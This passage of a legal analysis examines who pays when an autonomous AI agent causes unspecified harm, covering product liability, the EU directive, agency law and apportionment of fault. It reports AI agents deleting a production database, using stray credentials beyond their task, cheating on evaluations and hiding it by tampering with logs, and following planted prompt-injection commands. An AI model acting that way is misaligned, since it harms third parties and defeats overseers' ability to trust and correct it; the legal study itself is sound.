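The purposes of the rule give little reason to bar a claim by the third party whose data was deleted. That party had no contract in which it could have allocated the risk, and allowing its claim would not lead to an unlimited number of others. The rule is easier to justify for people affected less directly, such as a car-rental customer whose booking was lost with PocketOS's database. A court could allow the data owner's claim and still bar claims like the customer's.

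Statutes may also limit who can sue. Georgia's strict-liability law, which the court quotes in *Maynard*, protects "any natural person" injured in body or property. Under that wording, a company that lost its data cannot use the law and would have to plead negligence.

The economic-loss rule does not bar the patient's claim in the clinic version of the example, because the patient suffered a bodily injury. The patient can recover medical costs and lost wages as well as damages for the injury itself, though proving the defect and proximate cause remains difficult. One deletion could still leave a company with an uncompensated loss of $1,000,000 while a patient with a much smaller loss had a good claim.

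### The European directive

The European Union has settled several of these questions by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. Its recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity.

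A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A usage policy, or the argument that nobody expected the agent's behaviour, could therefore do little to protect a deployer.

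The directive also covers changes after sale. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose later if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. This rule may apply to a deployer that removes an essential safeguard.

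Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

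The last of these is close to the American malfunction rule, except that a European court must draw the inference, while an American jury may decline to. A further presumption applies when complicated technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that it is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also plead that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. The incidents of 2026 have made that defence very hard to argue for an agent that uses stray credentials.

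The third party in the storage example is a company, so it could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. It would have to rely on other national law, and in most countries would need to prove fault. The directive covers death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. The table compares three losses from the same faulty agent, assuming that the claimant can prove the defect and causation.

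| Loss | American product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A company's business data, worth $1,000,000 | Depends largely on whether the state treats data as property | Not covered |
| A private person's family photographs | The same dispute, usually over little money | Covered |
| A patient's injury | Covered | Covered |

Agents already on the European market stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. But if an update substantially modifies a product, the new directive's recitals treat the product as newly supplied on the date of the change. A deployer that gives an old agent a new model in 2027 could therefore bring it under the new rules.

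## When agency law makes the person served answer for the agent

If a human clerk had deleted the third party's data while working on a storage bill, the clerk's employer would be vicariously liable. The third party would have to prove only that the clerk did wrong while doing the employer's work, not that a company was careless or a design was defective. Agency law would give the third party the same advantage against the user of an AI system if the law could treat the system as it treats the clerk.

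### Authority and scope of employment

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency requires the consent of both the principal and the legal agent.

A legal agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that action. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority. A hotel that puts a clerk at its front desk normally has to honour the room rate the clerk quotes, even if the manager had privately told the clerk to charge more.

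These two rules mostly decide who must honour contracts and statements, so they do little to help the third party. The user never indicated that it wanted the agent to open a stranger's account, and the third party did not rely on the agent's authority because it did not know the agent existed.

Accidents come under the scope-of-employment rule, which makes an employer liable for torts that an employee commits while doing assigned work or following a course of conduct under the employer's control. The rule excludes "an independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. It applies only to employees, meaning legal agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how they do the work, so someone who hires a plumber is not usually liable for the plumber's torts.

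### Acts that the employer forbade

An employer cannot avoid this liability simply by forbidding the wrong. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London. The master argued that the cart had no reason to be in the City. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that a master is liable when a servant makes a detour on the master's business, even against implied orders, but not when the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus although his company had given its drivers written orders not to. The company was still liable because he was doing the job it had hired him for, even though he did it badly.

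*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) went further. A Coast Guard ship was being repaired in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. Judge Friendly, of the federal appeals court in New York, writes that a seaman came back drunk from shore leave and turned some wheels on the drydock wall. This opened valves that flooded tanks on one side of the dock, and the ship slid off its blocks. Petersen, in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, adds that the government's contract with the yard barred Coast Guard personnel from interfering with the yard's work.

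Friendly accepted that the seaman did nothing for the Coast Guard by turning the wheels, but he held the government liable anyway, because a business cannot justly disown accidents that are "characteristic of its activities". If the Coast Guard houses a crew on a ship in somebody else's dock, sailors will cross that dock late at night, and some will be drunk. Nobody had to foresee that a sailor would turn the wheels, and the yard did not have to name a precaution that the government had missed. But Friendly said the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, since the Coast Guard's work created no special risk there.

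The Restatement (Third) test still considers the employee's purpose, and under it the government would probably not be liable on these facts. States differ, and California's courts use a test close to Friendly's.

### Applying the tests to an agent

Suppose for the moment that an agent could be an employee. The two tests would then give these results.

| Unspecified action | Restatement: did the act serve the employer? | Friendly: was it a characteristic risk? |
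|---|---|---|
| Harmful means to an authorised goal | Within scope | Within scope |
| Misreading of a vague instruction | Within scope | Within scope |
| Breach of an express instruction | Usually within scope | Usually within scope |
| Pursuit of a goal nobody set | Doubtful | Within scope, if agents are known to do this |
| Act that an outsider's input induces | Usually within scope | Within scope |

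The storage example is an easy case. The agent used the credential while looking for savings, so the deletion was a detour within the employer's business. An agent that misreads "get rid of anything we don't need" is also doing its assigned work.

An instruction such as "delete nothing without asking first" limits how the agent does the job, much as the bus company's orders did in *Limpus*. An instruction that limits the job itself gives the employer a better argument that the act was outside the agent's scope. PocketOS could make that argument because it had assigned its agent to a practice copy of its system, and the agent deleted the real database. A court would probably still put the deletion within scope, because the agent was trying to fix a problem it had met in the assigned work.

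An employee who pays a forged invoice is still doing the employer's work, and the same reasoning covers an agent that follows a command planted in a document. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior (2020) treats a hacked system differently, suggesting that a hacker who takes control temporarily becomes the principal. Since victims can seldom find the hacker, she would pass liability to the designer, programmer or manufacturer rather than to owners and operators, who can do little to prevent hacking. That is sensible when a stranger seizes remote control, but it suits prompt injection less well, because the deployer decides which documents the agent reads and what it can do afterwards.

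The hard case is an agent that pursues a goal nobody set. Midway through the billing job, for example, the agent might start collecting credentials for later use. The Restatement's test depends on whether the employee meant to serve the employer, and nothing suggests that the agent did. Lior thinks the problem cannot arise, because an AI system, unlike a human servant, has no private life outside the job and no interests of its own. Its characteristic fault is "excessive loyalty", which means going to extremes to finish the task. On her view, nothing an AI system does can fall outside the scope of its principal's liability.

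Lior was writing about systems built for a single kind of task. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that today's agents pursue a task as they understand it and develop subgoals along the way, so their goals differ from those of their makers and users. The Hugging Face break-in supports both views. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated, including by interfering with logs. He called the attack "just an offshoot" of that more ambitious goal, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. An employee who cheats on the employer's test and then falsifies the records is hardly serving the employer. Yet the agents were cheating to earn a score that OpenAI had set them to earn, which is what Lior means by excessive loyalty.

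A court would find Friendly's test easier to apply here because it could ignore the software's intentions and ask whether cheating and concealment are typical risks of training and testing agents by score. They now plainly are. But the limit Friendly placed on his test would rarely protect an agent's employer. He could treat the dock and the bar differently because a sailor spends time away from the Coast Guard's business. An agent has no such time off, so his test would lead to nearly the same conclusion as Lior's.

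### Four premises that software does not fit

The third party's argument for vicarious liability needs four premises, and each of them is open to attack.

1. *The agent is somebody's employee.* Under the Restatement (Third), an employee is a kind of legal agent, and legal agents are persons who consent to act. A comment to the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and adds that a malfunction nobody anticipated does not turn a program into a legal agent. Desai (2026) sets the Restatement's account of agency beside the technical meaning of "AI agent", which is software that perceives, reasons and carries out a user's instructions. That second meaning requires no consent from anyone.
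2. *The employee committed a tort.* Without one, vicarious liability has nothing to transfer to the employer.
3. *The employee broke a duty that it owed.* The law imposes duties on persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since no law currently applies to either.
4. *The court can identify the employer.* The developer, the deployer and the user each direct the agent in some way.

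The first three objections are all versions of one objection, that the law treats software as a thing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) find in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. The law does hold people responsible for harm done by objects, but under rules other than agency law, such as product liability and strict liability for animals.

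Calling a program an instrument has different consequences in contract and in tort. If a company makes an offer through its software, the offer is the company's own. A company that injures someone through a machine has also acted for itself, but it is normally liable only if it was careless or the machine was defective. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning, despite regular servicing, is not negligent. The third party would therefore still have to prove fault or a defect.

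Vicarious liability can still help in a more limited way, by making employers answer for careless employees. An employee of the deployer decided what the agent could delete, and an employee of the user may have left a credential unsecured. If either was careless, their employer is liable for that carelessness, without any theory about software. This does not help when everyone was careful, which is when the third party most needs vicarious liability.

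### Who would the employer be?

Lior compares two ways to identify the principal. Israel's agency statute focuses on the mission and extends the relationship to any act reasonably required to carry it out, so the principal is whoever sent the legal agent on the mission. American law focuses on control. Lior prefers control because an AI system serves continuously and because she thinks liability should fall on whoever can best supervise and adjust the system.

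In the storage example, the two approaches lead to different answers. The user set the mission but chose only a goal, much like a customer who tells a plumber to stop a leak. The deployer determines how the agent works, through its tools, permissions and standing instructions, and can shut it down. Under the Restatement's definition of an employee, the deployer is therefore the better candidate for employer. The developer shaped the model's tendencies and may run the model on its own servers, but it usually has no control over a particular job.

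Lior wants the answer to depend on the circumstances. She expects the designer or manufacturer to be the principal more often while a technology is new, and the owner or operator more often once its use is widespread. One of her examples is a shopping centre's guard robot that runs over a small child. The shopping centre is the principal if it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the programmer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, both the programmer and the shopping centre are principals. She would make principals who share control jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. The Restatement also recognises coprincipals, who appoint one legal agent to act for them in the same matter, but users and deployers have seldom agreed to make such a joint appointment.

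The court also has to know which agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an assistant improve a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a group of low-cost agents. Three months later, the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The low-cost agents no longer exist, and every surviving system reports that it kept within its limits. Arbel and colleagues call tying each action to a human principal "thin" identification. A single deployer with good logs can do this, but it may not be possible when the work passes through a chain of services from several companies.

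### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

At the same Senate hearing, Paul Ohm suggested reading the incident reports with "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". This gets around the objection that software does not commit torts, because the reader imagines a human, sees an obvious wrong and attributes it to the company.

In the storage example, the substitution would make the deletion a clerk's intentional wrong, even if the clerk honestly believed that the files were not needed. The employer would owe the $1,000,000 even if it had been careful. The third party might also avoid the economic-loss rule more easily, because the deletion would then be the kind of intentional act that *Thyroff* requires.

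The test is persuasive on fairness grounds, for the reason Ayres and Balkin gave against letting people reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) adds a point about incentives, asking why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if cheaper AI systems also freed it from responsibility for mistakes.

But the substitution works neatly for OpenAI because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once. In the storage example, someone has to choose between writing "the deployer's employee" and "the user's employee", and the test doesn't help them choose. It also assumes that the law should treat software as if it were a person, which a court would have to decide. Ohm did not present it as a complete theory of liability. According to Liu, he told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might already cover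 such incidents, and he told Liu's publication, Tech Policy Press, that he would prefer clear legislation to "a lot of confusing case law".

A lawsuit against OpenAI may soon test the idea. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued the company in a California court under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". To win, the group will probably have to persuade the court that access by the agents counts as access by OpenAI.

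### Borrowing the rule without the employee

Lior accepts the first three objections. In her account, the autonomous agent is a legal agent only by analogy. It cannot pay damages, so the human principal is liable in its place. She concedes that this makes the principal's liability primary rather than vicarious.

Whether liability is vicarious or primary may matter to the defendant, though not to the victim. An employer who pays for a clerk's wrong can, at least in theory, recover the money from the clerk, while the principal of an AI system cannot recover it from the system. Some insurance policies also cover vicarious liability but not primary liability.

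Without the employee, however, Lior's proposal retains little of agency law. It drops consent, the employee's tort and the limits on scope, leaving a rule of strict liability under which whoever controls an AI system pays for the harm it does. Lior says she would favour this rule even if her readers rejected the analogy. A judge willing to adopt it doesn't need respondeat superior, the doctrine of employer's liability, and one who is unwilling will notice how many of the doctrine's usual requirements are missing. The analogy is more useful for identifying the defendant, which would be the company with the most control over the work.

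### Giving software duties

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that legislatures or courts make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. An agent that deleted a stranger's data would then itself have broken the law, and its principal could be vicariously liable under the ordinary rules.

An alternative to real duties is the fiction behind Ohm's test, which judges the agent's act as if a human had done it. The Institute for Law & AI prefers real duties for several reasons. Agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and reasoning almost perfectly about what their copies are thinking, and jurors would struggle to imagine a person in their place. The fiction also cannot apply a law written only for AI systems, since no human could break it.

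The argument is stronger for future cases than for those so far. It is easy to imagine a clerk using someone else's key. Even the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together, can easily be described as the work of a large and badly behaved staff, as Ohm argued. A court could use the fiction to decide cases like these without creating a new kind of legal actor.

Giving an agent real duties would still leave open who pays. An agent with no money cannot pay a judgment, so the third party would have to identify the agent's principal, and the proposal does not specify whether that is the deployer or the user.

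### Companies run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to have legal effect. The owners would give the certificate to a managing AI system, which could pass limited permissions to others.

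The certificate would connect each certified action to an A-corp and its owners. Arbel and colleagues also expect the arrangement to influence the AI systems themselves. A system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. An A-corp that pays damages has less of both, so its managers would have reason to avoid torts and to keep control away from systems with different goals.

That second effect depends on agents that pursue long-term goals and try to protect their resources. The agent in the storage example may exist for only an hour, so a fine on an A-corp a year later would not deter it. Arbel and colleagues would reply that the long-lived manager would have supervised the agent better, which is plausible but untested.

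The third party's more practical worry would be that the A-corp could not cover the loss. If the A-corp running the storage agent had assets of $50,000, the third party could collect only that much from it. Arbel and colleagues say that the owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have averted the harm, so the third party would again have to prove carelessness to recover the other $950,000. Deployers would therefore have a strong reason to keep few assets in their A-corps. The proposal would not improve the third party's position much unless it required A-corps to hold a minimum level of assets or carry insurance.

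### What courts have attributed to companies

For more than fifty years, courts and tribunals have held companies responsible for what their software did. Most of these decisions concern contracts and statements, and their reasoning does not easily apply when an agent deletes something.

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy from a date before his accident. The insurer blamed the computer, but a federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer does only what its programmers and operators tell it to do, so the error was theirs. The result still makes sense for contracts, but the reasoning is much weaker for a language model, because nobody at the deployer told the agent to use the credential.

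In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, explains that the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The ruling did not depend on how the software worked. Schneier sees a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. However, the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, so this was a negligence case and did not make a company liable without fault. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The passenger had relied on what the chatbot told him, unlike the third party in the storage example, who relied on nothing.

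A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier reports that Google argued users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling helps claimants because the court rejected the excuse that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. But the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, so it didn't need a theory of agency. The ruling may be overturned on appeal, and courts in other countries don't have to follow it.

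In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley, whom many employers had rejected, alleged that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated. In 2024 the judge let claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, since they had allegedly handed it their traditional job of turning applicants away. The ruling is more naturally read as treating Workday, a company and therefore a legal person, as the agent, although Frankfurt Kurnit describes the software itself as functioning as the employer's agent. The ruling also rests on discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and it did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

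In the storage example, that reading would make the deployer the user's legal agent and the AI system the deployer's tool. This avoids the objection that software cannot be a legal agent. However, it would not make the user liable for much, because the deployer is an independent business that controls its own methods.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is closer to a break-in. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon would probably succeed under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, and Perplexity has appealed. The judge readily treated the agent's access as Perplexity's, but Perplexity had built the agent to log in, so the case did not involve an action nobody had specified.

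### The English position

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on how English law would deal with harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The statement is not law, but judges may well find it persuasive. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it.

The taskforce starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so a claim must be against a person. It accepts that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI, but does not extend the doctrine to the AI system. Those who develop, deploy and operate AI will generally not be liable to people with whom they have no contract unless someone was negligent or deliberately did wrong. The third party in the storage example would therefore have to prove negligence. It would probably have a stronger claim against the deployer than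 against the developer, since the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty over uses they could not foresee.

English law does have one route to liability without carelessness that resembles vicarious liability. Whoever owes a non-delegable duty remains responsible for the work after giving it to somebody else, and a hospital owes its patients such a duty. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust took every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If the clinic in the storage example had itself used the agent, an injured patient might have a claim of this kind, but the company that lost its data would not, because it had no relationship with the deployer or the user.

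The taskforce also concedes that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless tort law develops. This is in tension with the taskforce's general confidence that existing principles will be enough, and Ohm's and Lior's replies would matter most here.

### Careless selection and supervision

One part of agency law works without treating software as a person. Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. Many courts also require a wrong by the employee, which would bring back the earlier difficulty. But the older Restatement (Second) of Agency extended the same idea to carelessness in using "improper persons or instrumentalities" for risky work, and a program is certainly an instrumentality.

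This is negligence, so a careful company still pays nothing. It helps the third party because courts already have a good idea of what a careful employer does. Just as an employer checks references before hiring a driver, a deployer can read the developer's published test results and run its own trial in which the agent comes across a credential it should not use. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how companies select vendors, test agents before release, monitor them and respond to incidents. In England, the taskforce considers that professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to investigate a new AI system properly or to oversee its output.

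The comparison with employees is weakest on supervision. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and the other usual remedies for disobedient legal agents may not work for AI systems, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time for a supervisor reading its output to step in. Careful supervision of an agent therefore has to happen mostly in advance, by limiting what it can access and requiring approval before it can complete certain actions.

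The duty not to keep a dangerous employee may prove more useful to claimants. An employer that keeps a driver on the road after two crashes will find it hard to argue that a third was bad luck. A deployer would be in much the same position if it knew its agent had used stray credentials and kept the same model running with the same permissions. Replacing a model is also usually far easier than dismissing a driver.

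## Dividing the damages among developer, deployer, user and victim

A jury could find the developer, the deployer and the user all liable for the same deletion, and could also find the company that lost its data partly at fault for keeping poor backups. It would then have to assign each of the four a percentage of the fault. The amount the company collects depends on those percentages and on the state's rules for when one of the parties cannot pay.

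### From all or nothing to percentages

Until well into the twentieth century, most common-law courts refused to divide a loss between a careless defendant and a careless victim. Under the rule of contributory negligence, a victim whose carelessness helped cause the harm recovered nothing. Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). A man had put a pole across part of a road in Derby, and another man, riding fast at dusk, hit it and fell. The rider lost his case because ordinary care would have let him avoid the pole. Courts later let a careless victim recover if the defendant had the last clear chance to prevent the accident, but this exception moved the whole loss to the defendant instead of dividing it.

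Under contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Comparative fault instead reduces the victim's damages by their percentage of responsibility. Mississippi adopted it by statute in 1910, Ontario in 1924 and the United Kingdom in 1945. Florida's highest court adopted it in 1973 and California's in 1975. Fewer than a quarter of the American states that use it have the "pure" version, under which a victim who is 90% responsible still recovers 10% of the loss. The others bar recovery when the victim's share reaches 50% or, in some states, exceeds it. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia have kept contributory negligence, as has the District of Columbia for most cases. Virginia has a very large number of data centres, so a company whose poor backups contributed to its loss could well sue there, and it might recover nothing.

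### What a jury weighs

Section 8 of the Restatement (Third) on apportionment lists two factors for setting each party's percentage of responsibility. The first is the nature of the party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to cause the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. A jury assigns percentages only to parties whose legal responsibility the evidence has established, so a user who did nothing careless gets none.

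Suppose the third party in the storage example has proved the following facts. The developer's tests showed its model using credentials it found, but the developer released it without the extra training. Reruns of the job show that this training would probably have prevented the deletion. The deployer let the agent delete anything without asking. The user, a firm that runs 250 such jobs a year, left stray credentials where the agent would search. A jury might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the deployer and 10% to the user.

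Those figures are defensible, but so are others. The first factor counts heavily against the developer, which knew most about the danger, while the second counts against the deployer, which acted later and closer to the loss. A jury that cared more about causation could swap their shares, because section 8 has no rule for weighing one factor against the other. Appeals courts seldom change the jury's division.

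The Hand formula does not settle the division either. On the invented figures, every dollar the developer failed to spend would have prevented about $3.30 of expected loss, compared with $2.25 for the deployer and about $42 for the user, who neglected an hour of tidying. A jury that compared only these ratios would blame the user most, but the parties' awareness is a good reason not to. The user may have had no idea what the agent did with credentials, while the developer had test results.

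### Comparing a defect with carelessness

Percentages are harder to justify when one party is strictly liable, because that party may have no carelessness to compare. The Supreme Court of California faced this problem twice in 1978.

In *Daly v. General Motors*, Kirk Daly died after his Opel hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway and he was thrown from the car. His family blamed a badly designed door latch. General Motors had evidence that he had been drinking and had neither fastened his seat belt nor locked the door. Opponents of comparison argued that a jury cannot weigh a product's defect against a driver's negligence. The majority thought juries could do so in practice, and that it was unfair for other buyers to bear the part of the loss that a careless user had caused. It held that a jury should reduce the award by the victim's share of the responsibility. Justice Mosk, dissenting,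 objected that the court was bringing negligence back into strict products liability, which it had built to work without that concept.

*Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* extended the idea to defendants. A shopping cart had injured a customer, who won $25,000. The jury put 80% of the responsibility on Safeway, which had been careless, and 20% on Nest-Kart, the cart's maker, which was only strictly liable. The trial judge had made each pay half, but the Supreme Court held that the jury's percentages should apply, which made Safeway's share $20,000 and Nest-Kart's $5,000.

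If the third party proves only that the model was defective, the developer will want to compare itself to Nest-Kart and the deployer to Safeway. Weighing the developer's strict liability against the deployer's negligence is less awkward for a model than it was for the cart. A claim about the model's design usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative existed, and the jury can use that proof to judge how bad the developer's choice was. The objection that the two kinds of liability are too different to compare is stronger where a statute makes a company pay without any inquiry into its choices.

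### Who pays when somebody cannot

Under several liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, each owes the full amount, and a defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a claim for contribution. Indemnity shifts the entire loss to someone else, usually because a contract requires it.

The two rules produce the same final payments as long as everyone can pay. They differ when the deployer is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it owes. The table shows the $1,000,000 loss divided by the shares above, and then with 20% assigned to the third party for poor backups. In the second case, the developer's share is 40%, the deployer's 32% and the user's 8%, in the same proportions as before.

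| Situation | Developer pays | Deployer pays | User pays | Third party bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone solvent | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Deployer insolvent, several | $500,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Deployer insolvent, joint and several | $833,333 | $0 | $166,667 | $0 |
| Third party 20% responsible, everyone solvent | $400,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| The same, deployer insolvent, several | $400,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $520,000 |
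| The same, deployer insolvent, joint and several | $666,667 | $0 | $133,333 | $200,000 |
| The same, with reallocation | $588,235 | $0 | $117,647 | $294,118 |

Some states use reallocation, the compromise in the last row. It spreads the missing share over everyone assigned a percentage of fault, including the victim. It seems the fairest of the three when the victim was partly responsible, though it takes more work to administer.

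Joint and several liability can be harsh on the user. The victim may collect the whole $1,000,000 from a user that was 10% responsible, leaving the user to recover the rest from the developer. Several liability is harsh on the victim instead, who can't recover the deployer's share if the deployer is bankrupt. When the victim was blameless, joint and several liability has the better case, because someone who did nothing wrong has a stronger claim to avoid that loss than someone who was slightly at fault.

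American states differ on joint and several liability. Florida has largely abolished it. California keeps it for economic losses such as lost data and medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. Suppose the clinic's patient has $300,000 in medical costs and lost wages and $700,000 in damages for pain, and the deployer is insolvent. In California the patient would collect the full $300,000 and 60% of the $700,000, for a total of $720,000. England, Singapore and most of Canada keep joint and several liability. The European directive also applies it to companies that are liable for the same damage, and it does not let a manufacturer pay less because a third party contributed to the harm. A court may still reduce the award if the victim was partly at fault.

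The poor backups made the deletion more expensive but did not cause it, much as an unfastened seat belt makes the injuries from a crash worse. Under the Restatement, courts should separate such parts of a loss before assigning percentages. If good backups would have cut the loss to $300,000, the third party's carelessness contributed only to the other $700,000. Its 20% share would then apply only to that amount, and it would bear $140,000.

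### A percentage for the agent

Jurors may want to assign some of the fault to the agent. In experiments by Carro and Lagnado, people rated an AI that chose to hack as far more of a cause than the user who had asked for money. Suppose a jury assigns the agent 60% and divides the rest in the original proportions, so that the developer gets 20%, the deployer 16% and the user 4%. Under several liability, the third party would collect $400,000 and lose the agent's $600,000 share, even though every company involved was careless and solvent.

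The same problem could arise in states that keep joint liability for the main wrongdoer. Iowa applies it only to economic losses, and only if a defendant's share of fault is at least half. A developer found 50% at fault would owe all of the third party's economic losses. If the agent were also assigned fault, the developer's share would fall below half and it would owe only $200,000.

A defendant could reasonably argue that jurors should be allowed to assign a share of fault to the agent itself. Many states already let juries assign shares to those not in court, including bankrupt companies and drivers who fled the scene. Florida's courts have done so since *Fabre v. Marin* (1993). The agent's inability to pay is therefore no reason to exclude it. And if jurors believe the agent was mostly responsible, forcing them to divide 100% of the fault among the people and companies involved may make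 each company pay for more than its own fault.

But unlike the agent, the absent driver is a person who broke a duty. When brakes fail, a jury considers the fault of whoever made or neglected them and assigns no share to the brakes themselves. Giving the agent its own share would also count the same failure twice, because the model's tendency to use stray credentials is what the developer failed to correct and the deployer failed to contain. California's AB 316 is consistent with this approach, since it refers to the fault of other persons and entities.

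Proposals to give software legal duties could therefore leave victims in several-liability states worse off than today, because an agent with duties but no money could become another wrongdoer from whom the victim cannot collect. A legislature could avoid this by making the agent's principal vicariously liable, since under the Restatement the principal is then liable for the agent's entire share.

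Section 14 of the Restatement deals with a similar problem among humans. A party that is liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. If a landlord leaves a broken lock unrepaired and an intruder attacks a tenant, jurors will naturally blame the intruder most. Without this rule, the landlord would pay very little for failing to prevent the kind of harm the lock was meant to prevent. Florida's highest court reached much the same result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), when it refused to let Walmart reduce its liability by blaming an unknown gunman in its car park.

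Section 14 applies fairly directly if a stranger plants a malicious command that makes the agent delete the data, at least if the stranger's act is an intentional tort. If a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the stranger and 16% to a deployer that took no precautions against prompt injection, the deployer would be liable for both shares.

The rule does not literally apply to an agent that acts on its own, because software cannot commit an intentional tort, but its reasoning carries over. If a court assigned the agent a 60% share, the developer and the deployer should each be liable for that share as well as their own, because both failed to guard against the very thing the agent did. The third party could then collect up to $800,000 from the developer or $760,000 from the deployer, but no more than $1,000,000 in all. The user, whose job was not to restrain the agent, would owe $40,000. This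 result is tolerable, but a court can achieve most of it more simply by leaving the agent off the verdict form.

### Benavides v. Tesla

No reported American decision has yet divided damages for an agent's unspecified action in a case like the storage example. The nearest jury verdict concerns a car crash. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

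Tesla blamed the driver, a defense that had worked before. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. In this case the victims were bystanders, and Judge Beth Bloom ruled before trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

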